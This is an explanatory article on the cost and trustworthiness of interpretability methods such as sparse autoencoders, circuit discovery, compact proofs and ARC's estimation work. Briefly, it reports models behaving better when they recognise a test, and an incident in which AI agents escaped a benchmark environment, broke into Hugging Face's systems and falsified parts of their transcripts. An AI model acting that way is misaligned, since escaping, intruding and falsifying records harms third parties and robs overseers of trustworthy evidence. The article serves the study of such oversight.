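# The practical limits of interpretability: what it costs to look inside AI systems and how far the results can be trusted

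## What does it mean to interpret an AI system, and what would it take to do it at scale?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model does by examining the numbers inside it as well as the text it produces. Most current work concerns language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers design the training process, and training produces the model's internal mechanisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers almost never understand those mechanisms, and that a model can become capable without anyone understanding them.

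The usual way to learn about a model is through black-box methods, which use only its inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several weaknesses. Two models can give identical answers while one uses a sound method and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may recognise a test and behave better during it. And a test can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. White-box methods, which use the model's internals, are meant to address these weaknesses.

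### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. It first swaps each token for a list of numbers, often thousands of numbers long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "bank" comes out differently after "river" than after "savings". A second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms each token's list separately. Both steps add their result to the list they received. Leaving out some rescaling, layer *n* computes:

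*h′* = *hₙ₋₁* + attention(*hₙ₋₁*)

*hₙ* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

Here *hₙ* is the activation, the list of numbers the model has computed for a token by the end of layer *n*. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the text and runs again. Each layer only adds to the activation, so an activation is the sum of the starting list and the contributions of the layers so far. Researchers can therefore ask what each part of the model contributed.

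The weights are the numbers set during training that determine what the attention and MLP steps do. Anyone who has them can compute every activation exactly for any text, which no neuroscientist can do for a brain. But this complete record is not enough to understand the model. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that researchers with full access to an image classifier still could not say how it tells a cat from a dog.

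Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding a system requires a compact description of it. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing, although the game can unfold in 255,168 ways. Nobody knows a short set of rules that plays Go as well as the best programs, and any short list leaves out a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording expect broadly capable systems to be even harder to compress, because much of what those systems store is plain fact about the world. For example, no shorter principle implies that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that children and clowns hold them.

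*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) is more hopeful. It grants that some networks may have no satisfying description, but argues that every network should have some description shorter than the full list of its weights and activation values. That may well be right, but the shorter description might still be too long to help much. For a model with a trillion weights, a description a thousand times shorter would have a billion entries.

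Sharkey and colleagues define understanding by what it allows, which avoids the question of how short is short enough. A person understands a network's decision-making to the extent that knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs is an enormous task, but the definition also covers practical goals that can be quite small.

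### The things researchers look for

The most obvious unit to study is the neuron, one of the model's built-in computing units. A neuron in an MLP multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, giving one number per token. Suppose, in an easy case from Barez and colleagues, that a neuron gives a large number whenever the token is "blue" and stays near zero otherwise, and that turning it up or down moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. Then it is fair to say that the neuron stands for blue.

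Many neurons, by contrast, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that look unrelated. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Seeing that neuron active does not reveal which of these is present.

So researchers look instead for features, patterns in the activations that each stand for one concept. A feature is often a direction, meaning a fixed set of proportions among the numbers in the list. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns. Researchers still dispute this explanation for large models. In a simple case, an activation with only two numbers can represent three concepts if their directions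 are 120 degrees apart. The direction identifies a concept without error when that concept is present alone, but when two are present together, their patterns partly cancel and each registers at half strength. Superposition is therefore useful only when most concepts are absent most of the time, as they are in most text.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to undo the packing. It is a second network that rewrites an activation *x* as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

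*x* ≈ *b* + *f₁d₁* + *f₂d₂* + *f₃d₃* + …

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, each *f* is the strength of that feature on this token, and *b* is a constant. Training penalises both the error in the rewritten activation and the total of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes most of the *f* values to zero. In an invented example, the activation at "Paris" might be rewritten as 0.8 of a "French city" feature plus 0.3 of a "place to travel" feature, with thousands of others at zero. The features have no names at first, so a person or another model has to read the texts that activate each one and propose a label.

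Researchers break a model's activity into features because it has too many possible internal states to examine one by one. Bricken and colleagues note that the space of these states grows exponentially as models get larger. They studied a layer with 512 neurons. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, the layer would have 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible states. One of their dictionaries had 4,096 features. If people can understand those features one at a time, they would need only 4,096 descriptions.

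A circuit is a set of parts, such as features or neurons, whose connections together produce one behaviour. The best-known example completes repeated text. Suppose a document mentions "Ana Ruiz" and later has "Ana" again. At "Ruiz", one attention head (a unit of the attention step) adds to the activation the information that the previous word was "Ana". At the second "Ana", another head finds the position carrying that information and raises the probability of "Ruiz". A related object, the attribution graph, maps which features influenced which others and the output for one prompt.

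Two other tools examine activations without tracing any mechanism. A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from activations. To build a probe for nouns, a researcher collects activations at words whose part of speech is known and fits a weighted sum that separates nouns from the rest. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it. An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to turn an activation into a text description. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a verbalizer applied to Claude partway through a rhyming couplet produced a description in which the model planned to end the line with "rabbit", before that word had appeared.

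### Three jobs

People may interpret a model for different purposes, and a tool that suits one can be useless for another.

The most ambitious goal is to explain a whole model. Sharkey and colleagues break this reverse engineering into steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does and how the parts interact, then test the descriptions. If the test fails, the researcher revises the description or the parts. A complete account could support claims about what a model will never do, but producing one is demanding because a dangerous mechanism might be in any part left out.

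Investigating one incident is a narrower task. The investigator already has a transcript and a suspicious action, and wants to know what led to it. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that such investigations at the AI company Anthropic often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its context drove the decision. An investigator can spend days on a few hundred tokens, but needs access to the model that was involved, which investigators do not always get.

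In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days on site reconstructing what happened from about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that METR found agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The models' activations might have provided further evidence, but METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not either.

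The remaining job is to monitor every conversation a deployed model has. The aim is to raise an alarm when something is wrong, not to explain the model fully. Developers already monitor the reasoning that models write out before answering, but Lindsey worries that this will become less informative as models do more of their work without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. A monitor has to be affordable to run on all traffic, where even a small error rate produces many errors. With a million conversations a day, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand sends a thousand innocent conversations to human reviewers daily.

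### What the work requires

Each job needs access to the model's internals, computing power, expert time and a way to check the answer. The jobs differ in how much of each they need and in how each requirement grows.

Access means holding the weights, or having an interface through which researchers can record activations and change them during a run. A customer who uses a model through a chat window has neither. Saving activations takes more storage as the text gets longer. In an imaginary model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers in each activation, stored at two bytes per number, saving every activation would take 2 megabytes per token, or 200 gigabytes for a transcript of 100,000 tokens. Saving the text and recomputing the activations later takes far less storage, but that works only if someone has kept the exact weights and will let the investigator run them.

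The computing power needed depends heavily on the tool. Applying a probe takes about one multiplication for each number in the activation, which is trivial compared with running the model. A sparse autoencoder must be trained separately on a very large set of activations, and bigger models have more layers and longer activations to cover. Verbalizers take a lot of computing each time they are used. Anthropic reports that its version writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so describing one activation per token of that 100,000-token transcript would mean generating tens of millions of tokens. Studying more behaviours adds more work for probes than for the other tools, because each new property needs a new probe and new labelled examples, whereas the same dictionary or verbalizer can serve many questions.

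Expert time may be a harder constraint than computing, because it is more difficult to buy. Barez and colleagues list both among the demands of mechanistic work, along with experimental complexity and slow iteration. A larger model has more parts that could matter, and the computation behind a behaviour may spread across many of them. Long outputs add to the work because most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token. An answer of 1,000 tokens could call for 1,000 analyses, and somebody would then have to work out how they fit together. Nanda, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models and long chains of reasoning. AI systems can do part of the work, but someone then has to check it.

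Interpretability differs most from the rest of machine learning in how its results are checked. An engineer training a model can tell whether it is improving from one number, its error on unseen data. Bricken and colleagues looked for an equivalent measure for their features but found none that was satisfactory. The main substitute is intervention, in which researchers change the part of the model thought to cause a behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. In a large model with redundant pathways, a second mechanism may take over when the researcher removes the first, so a real cause can look irrelevant. An explanation that holds for one set of prompts may fail on another, so explaining more behaviours requires more tests. In a long transcript, changing an early token can alter everything the model writes afterwards, so the researcher ends up comparing two different episodes.

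### Plausible, faithful and useful

Suppose a model gives a job applicant a low rating, and an interpretability tool attributes this to the applicant's lack of experience. The explanation is plausible, because a human recruiter might have had the same reason, but it is faithful only if it matches what the model computed. If changing the features for experience does not change the rating, while changing the features for the applicant's home address raises it, the explanation is false.

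Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often demonstrate that an explanation is understandable but pay less attention to whether it is faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations over true ones. Verbalizers clearly carry this risk, because a language model produces fluent text whether or not the text is right. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that their training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. It rewards text from which a second model can rebuild the original activation, in the hope that accurate text does this best.

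An explanation is useful if it helps someone do something better than they could without it. Barez and colleagues propose measuring this by asking people to predict what a model will do on new inputs, with and without the explanation, and taking the difference between the success rates. Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not be useful, since a circuit with 50,000 connections may help nobody. A probe can be useful without explaining misbehaviour if it catches it. Nanda, Smith and colleagues have refocused their team on usefulness, moving from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving safety problems directly.

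How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on what it is used for. An operator can rely on an alarm that explains nothing if someone has measured how often it is wrong. If an incident report gets the cause wrong, the developer will fix the wrong thing. Certifying that a model has no hidden goal requires the most faithfulness, because even if 99% of the model's computation is faithfully explained, the goal could be in the other 1%.

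## Does theory set a minimum cost for explaining a neural network?

No known theorem sets a minimum amount of work for explaining a particular trained model. Theorists have shown that some versions of the task almost certainly have no fast method that works in every case. They have also found ways to establish the behaviour of some small or artificial networks with far less computation than testing them would take. Applying either kind of result to a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, requires assumptions that nobody has yet justified.

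### Finding the smallest circuit

Small circuits are easier for people to understand. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) formulates the search for them as a set of exact mathematical problems about multilayer perceptrons, networks that have MLP layers but no attention. The central problem is to decide, given a network, one input and a number *k*, whether some set of at most *k* neurons gives the same output as the full network on that input after all the other neurons are removed. Such a set is a sufficient circuit. A stricter version requires the set to match the full network on every possible input. Other problems concern which neurons a researcher would have to remove or overwrite to change the output.

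Many of these problems, including both versions of the smallest-circuit problem, are NP-hard. Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check, which includes many problems in scheduling, packing and routing. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem in over fifty years, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

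Testing every subset of a network's parts quickly becomes impractical as the number of parts grows. A network with 100 removable parts has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take about 4 × 10¹³ years, or 3,000 times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more parts in the same time. The version of the problem that covers every input is harder still, because even one candidate can be slow to check. A network with 50 yes-or-no inputs, for example, has about 10¹⁵ combinations of input values to compare.

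In practice, researchers use shortcuts such as greedy search, which goes through the parts one at a time, deletes each, and restores it only if the output changes. That takes 100 tests for 100 parts, or at most 5,050 if the search starts again after each deletion until it can delete nothing more. But the resulting circuit may be much larger than the smallest one. Suppose neuron A can produce a behaviour alone, and 50 other neurons can produce it only together. If the search tests A first, it deletes A, because the other 50 keep the output the same. It then cannot delete any of the 50, so it ends with a circuit 50 times larger than necessary.

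A search that tests parts one at a time also fails to remove parts that cancel each other out. If one neuron adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, deleting either one alone changes the output, so the search keeps both, even though deleting both would leave the output unchanged. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a similar problem with a widely used set of formal criteria, under which a circuit can pass as minimal even when a smaller circuit inside it also passes.

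Adolfi and colleagues prove that many of their problems stay hard even when an approximate answer is enough, such as a circuit that is nearly the smallest, and even when certain features of the network or circuit are small. They also find some easier problems. One is to find neurons that are active on one given set of inputs and inactive on another, which only requires running the network on those inputs. Another is to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron whose removal would make it insufficient.

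A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find. If we delete a network's 100 neurons one at a time in a fixed order, we start with a full network that gives the right output and end with an empty one that doesn't, so some deletion must break the behaviour. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a deletion in about seven tests. But the guarantee is weak, since a circuit with 99 of the 100 neurons might qualify.

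An engineer who wants to find and fix a fault may be satisfied with a circuit of 60 parts when 40 would be enough. The missing guarantee matters more when someone concludes that the model does not use the parts left out, because different circuits can fit the same behaviour.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Even the smallest circuit for one input guarantees nothing about the model's behavior on other inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) sought to cover all inputs by turning explanations into proofs of a model's accuracy. They judge a proof by its length, measured as the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out, and by how close the accuracy it guarantees is to the model's real accuracy.

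The researchers trained 151 very small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time. Examining the weights showed that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that rely on this explanation to different degrees. The longest proof ignores it and runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A much shorter one splits the model into its separate paths and proves that checking sequences with at most three distinct numbers covers every case. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation and replace parts of the model with simple approximations.

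| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the full explanation, with approximations | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proof in the middle row cuts computation by a factor of about four million and gives up less than five percentage points of accuracy. It also scales better with longer inputs. Going from four numbers to eight would multiply the number of possible inputs by 16.8 million but only quadruple the leading term in the proof's computation. However, that term also grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have 10¹⁵ combinations of three tokens, so it would need proofs like the one in the bottom row, which lose much more accuracy.

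The loss comes from the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out. In these models, a product of several matrices (grids of weights) determines how much attention each number gets. Each matrix is close to a simple pattern plus a small remainder that looks like noise. When the model runs, the remainders mostly don't build up, but someone writing a proof can't assume that without a reason, so they must allow for the worst way the remainders could combine. Gross and colleagues found that this worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying the full matrices avoided the problem but made the proof longer.

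Depth should make this worse. If the worst-case error estimate tripled at each layer, it would be 59,049 times larger after ten layers, even if the real error never grew. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the noise stays small. If so, a person could understand everything important about a model and still have no short proof of how it behaves.

The method also gives a way to grade explanations. Among short proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be tighter when a model's weights were closer to the simple pattern in the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a test of both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

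### Predicting a network's behaviour from its weights

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates that hold in typical cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, has made such estimates its main line of research. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC judges its success against the obvious alternative, which is to run the network on random inputs and average the results.

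Sampling is reliable but slow to improve. With 1/ε² samples, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the network's output, so making the typical error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. ARC conjectures that for every network there is an explanation, no longer than roughly the list of weights, that lets an algorithm do at least as well:

time ≤ *C* × (1/ε²) × (time for one run of the network)

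average squared error ≤ ε² × (variance of the output)

Here *C* is a constant. An explanation could just contain the answer, so ARC requires the algorithm to handle a range of randomly chosen questions about the network. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it may not assume that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the algorithm then finds an output of 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm would adjust its estimate only for those 100 inputs and stay near 0, unless it were given an explanation of why the other inputs should also produce 1.

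The purpose of all this effort is to estimate the risk of rare disasters. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and observing it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million runs in all.

ARC wants a program to read these explanations. They may be as large and opaque as the network itself, so ARC does not expect people to understand them. In a version of the conjecture meant for practical use, finding the explanation takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to train the network. If the two took equally long, explaining a model would double the cost of producing it. That would be very expensive for a frontier model, but far from impossible.

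By the end of 2025, ARC had methods for a few mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) gave the first full result for neural networks, a method that beats sampling on multilayer perceptrons with random weights.

Their method works out how each layer changes the statistics of the activations. For example, a neuron might compute 0.6*x₁* + 0.8*x₂* and replace any negative total with zero, where *x₁* and *x₂* are independent and follow the standard bell curve. The total has variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so it follows the same curve, and we can calculate the neuron's average output without running it. The average is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, whereas an estimate from 100 random runs would typically be off by about 0.06. In later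 layers the activations are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve, so the algorithm also tracks cumulants, which describe these departures. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation and, in wide networks, gives a better estimate.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a network with a fixed number of layers and *n* neurons in each layer, their best algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to *n*/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². The proof assumes that the neurons apply polynomial functions and that the target error is small enough. In tests with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

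The algorithm did particularly well on rare events. With a computing budget equal to 5,695 samples, sampling is useless for events much rarer than one in 5,695, but the algorithm's relative error was under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that.

These figures count arithmetic operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) acknowledges that the algorithms often run slower than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware. A bigger limitation is that the networks are untrained. In a random network, the departures from a bell curve are small and orderly. Training can make particular complicated departures important, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the step to trained networks to be much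 harder.

A little evidence comes from trained language models. In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton of ARC describes tests on models with one to four layers, in which methods that used the models' internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling did. The best methods still used sampling, but they chose inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrected for that choice.

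### What carries over to trained models

NP-hardness describes how the work of solving a whole family of problems grows in the worst case, so it can't be used to predict the work needed for any single network. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is also NP-hard, yet mathematicians have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of places. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks may likewise have properties that make circuits easier to find. There is some reason to hope so, since these networks were built in small steps and were not selected for being hard to interpret. But if P ≠ NP, as is usually assumed, the theorems rule out a fast method that always finds the smallest circuit in any network. A researcher who claims to have such a method for trained networks therefore has to explain which of their properties makes it possible.

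The worst case matters again if something selects for unreadable weights. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an essay by an ARC researcher, concedes that ordinary analysis would be hopeless on a network scrambled this way. ARC proposes to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. That would not help an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights. The approach is also mostly a plan so far, and the essay admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of learned structure.

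The successes are at least as hard to extrapolate. The four-number models have one layer and do a single task whose correct answer is already known. The random networks with four hidden layers of width 256 have about 330,000 weights, but they have not learned anything. Very small trained networks can be much harder to understand. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32. ARC's standard of understanding is unusually strict, but the gap between 32 and 330,000 weights suggests that how hard a network is to explain depends more on what it has learned than on how many weights it has.

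The claim that trained networks have good explanations at all is still a conjecture. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which is roughly the view that neural networks have explanations people can understand. They offer a strong and a weak version and invite mathematicians to formalise both before trying to prove them. Formalising them would require defining which explanations a given kind of mind can grasp and what counts as understanding "most" of a model's behaviour. ARC's conjecture could be true even if this principle is false, because the explanations might exist but be usable only by a computer.

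Even if a good explanation exists, it may be hard to find. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, says it is very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always ended up explaining the surprising patterns they found. But Christiano gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was.

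## How much computing power does it take to split a large model into readable parts?

Most practical work on splitting models into parts relies on sparse autoencoders, and the computation they require is fairly easy to estimate. For a model with 70 billion weights, training an autoencoder with a million features at every layer would take about 2% of the computation used to train the model. With 16 million features per layer, the size OpenAI used for a single layer of GPT-4 in 2024, it would take closer to 80%. Even then, the features would miss much of what the model computes.

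### Training a dictionary step by step

A researcher first collects activations, by picking a layer, running the model on billions of tokens of ordinary text and recording the activation at that layer for every token. An encoder then multiplies each activation *x* by a grid of weights to get one score per feature, and a selection rule keeps a few high scores and sets the rest to zero. A decoder adds up the remaining features' directions, weighted by their scores, which gives a reconstruction *x̂*:

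*f* = select(*W*ₑₙ꜀ *x* + *b*ₑₙ꜀)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, used this one:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (number of active features)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and *λ* is the penalty for each feature used. If *λ* is 0.1 and two features reconstruct an activation with a squared error of 0.25, the loss is 0.45. A third feature that cut the error to 0.05 would lower the loss to 0.35, so training would favour using it. If it cut the error only to 0.20, the loss would rise to 0.50.

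Bricken and colleagues instead penalised total strength, which shrinks every strength towards zero, including the correct ones. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues removed the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their encoder always keeps the *k* highest scores, so the loss is just the squared error.

Large dictionaries also tend to contain many dead features, which stop activating during training and never recover. In some of OpenAI's tests, up to 90% of features died. OpenAI cut this to 7% in its largest dictionary by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and training dead features to predict the remaining error.

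A transcoder works like an autoencoder, but it uses the input to an MLP step to approximate that step's output, so its features describe a computation and not just a state. For a single layer, it takes about as much computing power as an autoencoder of the same size.

### The bill for a 70-billion-weight model

Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, the activations for one token take up:

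8,192 × 2 bytes × 80 layers ≈ 1.3 megabytes

The activations recorded for a billion tokens therefore fill about 1.3 petabytes, or 1,300 one-terabyte drives. Lieberum and colleagues used more text and more detail, training each dictionary on 4 to 16 billion tokens, storing numbers at 32 bits and recording three places in every layer. At that level of detail, 8 billion tokens from the 70-billion-weight model would fill roughly 60 petabytes.

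As a rule of thumb, running a network takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training it takes about six. A dictionary of one million features needs an encoder and a decoder, each with 8,192 weights per feature.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in one dictionary | 2 × 8,192 × 1 million | 16 billion |
| Training one dictionary, per token | 6 × 16 billion | 10¹¹ operations |
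| Running the model, per token | 2 × 70 billion | 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations |
| Training 80 dictionaries, per token | 80 × 10¹¹ | 8 × 10¹² operations |

So training one dictionary takes a little less computation per token than running the model, and training one for every layer takes about 56 times as much as running it. With 16 billion tokens of text, the total is about 1.3 × 10²³ operations. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, that took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so training the dictionaries would take about 2% as much computation as training the model. On chips that sustain 400 trillion operations a second and rent for an assumed $4 an hour, the dictionaries would cost about $350,000. That would strain a university group's budget, but not that of a company that can train such a model.

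Most of this arithmetic is multiplication by zero. If 100 features out of a million are active, the decoder needs only 100 of its million directions, and training needs to update only the weights belonging to those 100. The encoder still has to score all million features to determine which to keep. Gao and colleagues wrote software that skips the zeros and calculated that it could cut computation by up to a factor of six, since scoring the features is one of six operations of equal size. In the example, a sixfold cut would reduce the computation for all layers from 56 runs of the model to about nine.

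Storing activations saves a larger share of the computation when training itself takes less. With sparse computation, training a dictionary on one layer takes about an eighth as much work per token as running the model, so a researcher who reran the model for every new dictionary would spend most of the computing budget on those reruns. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to train many versions of each dictionary on the same data, with different values of *λ*. They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

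Those repeated runs can take more computing time than training the final product. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), training five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, took about 140 chip-hours on Nvidia H200s, while the training runs and tuning at just one layer took about 300. One evaluation needed another 40 chip-hours to save activations, then 50,000 to 80,000 calls to Claude as a judge. Labelling every feature, usually also done by a language model, requires further computation.

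Tools that span several layers are much harder to scale. Cross-layer transcoders can produce simpler attribution graphs, but each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, with a separate direction for each. With 80 layers, there are 3,240 pairs of input and output layers, so a million features per layer would require about 27 trillion weights, nearly 400 times as many as the model has. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) found that with sparse computation, the number of operations grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but the number of weights still grows with the square of the number of layers. The team built cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion weights. For the larger models, they trained a related tool on four layers.

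### What laboratories have built

The largest published dictionaries date from 2024, and each covers a single layer. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained one with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only 12 million remained active. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, but lacked the computing power to continue until it stopped improving.

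Later releases have mostly aimed for breadth. The main Gemma Scope release has more than 400 autoencoders, covering every layer of models with 2 and 9 billion weights and three layers of one with 27 billion. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 22 petabytes of activations and used over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so they used at least 6 × 10²², about half the estimate for the 70-billion-weight model.

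Gemma Scope 2 extended this to every layer of all five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion weights. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained tools with over a trillion weights in total. The five models together have about 44 billion weights, so the tools have more than 20 times as many weights as the models. Many of the tools are alternatives to one another, so nobody would need them all at once.

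*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides autoencoders for every layer of seven models. The two largest are a conventional model with 27 billion weights and one with 35 billion that uses only a fraction of them for each token. The autoencoders for the 27-billion-weight model have about 82,000 features at each of its 64 layers. One full set has about 54 billion weights, twice as many as the model itself.

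| Release | Largest model | Layers covered | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | one | 34 million |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | one | 16 million |
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2 9B | all 42 | up to 131,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Gemma 3 27B | all | up to about 260,000 |
| Qwen-Scope, 2026 | Qwen3.5 35B | all 40 | up to 131,000 |

(For Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, the table leaves out dictionaries that cover only a few layers, including those for Gemma 2 27B.)

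No public set of sparse autoencoders appears to cover every layer of a model as large as the 70-billion-weight example, let alone a frontier model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trained autoencoders on Llama 3.1 70B in 2026, but at only one layer, with 32,768 features and 5 million tokens of text. A typical Gemma Scope autoencoder was trained on 1,600 times as much text. Companies may have larger unpublished sets.

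Covering as many layers as the newer releases, with dictionaries as large as the older ones, would take far more computing power. Training 16 million features at each of 80 layers on 40 billion tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 80% of what it took to train the 70-billion-weight model. Ideal sparse computation would reduce that share to about 13%.

It is unclear how many features are enough, but the number seems to grow with the size of the model. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Larger dictionaries also need more training text. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. Ten times as many features would need about 4.5 times as much text and 45 times as much computation.

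### What the reconstruction leaves out

A reconstruction is never exact. To see how much the error matters, researchers replace the model's activation with the reconstruction, run the remaining layers as usual, and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Many papers report the result as a percentage of "loss recovered", where 0% means the model does as badly as it would with the activation set to all zeros, and 100% means it does as well as the original model. OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%.

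The percentage of loss recovered can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because setting an activation to zero damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. Suppose a model's prediction loss is 2.0, rises to 12.0 with the activation zeroed, and is 2.25 with the dictionary's reconstruction. The dictionary then recovers 97.5% of the loss. But improvements late in training are small and take a lot of computing power, so a model with a loss of 2.0 might take ten times as much computing to train as one with a loss of 2.25. By that measure, the reconstruction loses the benefit of 90% of the computing used in training.

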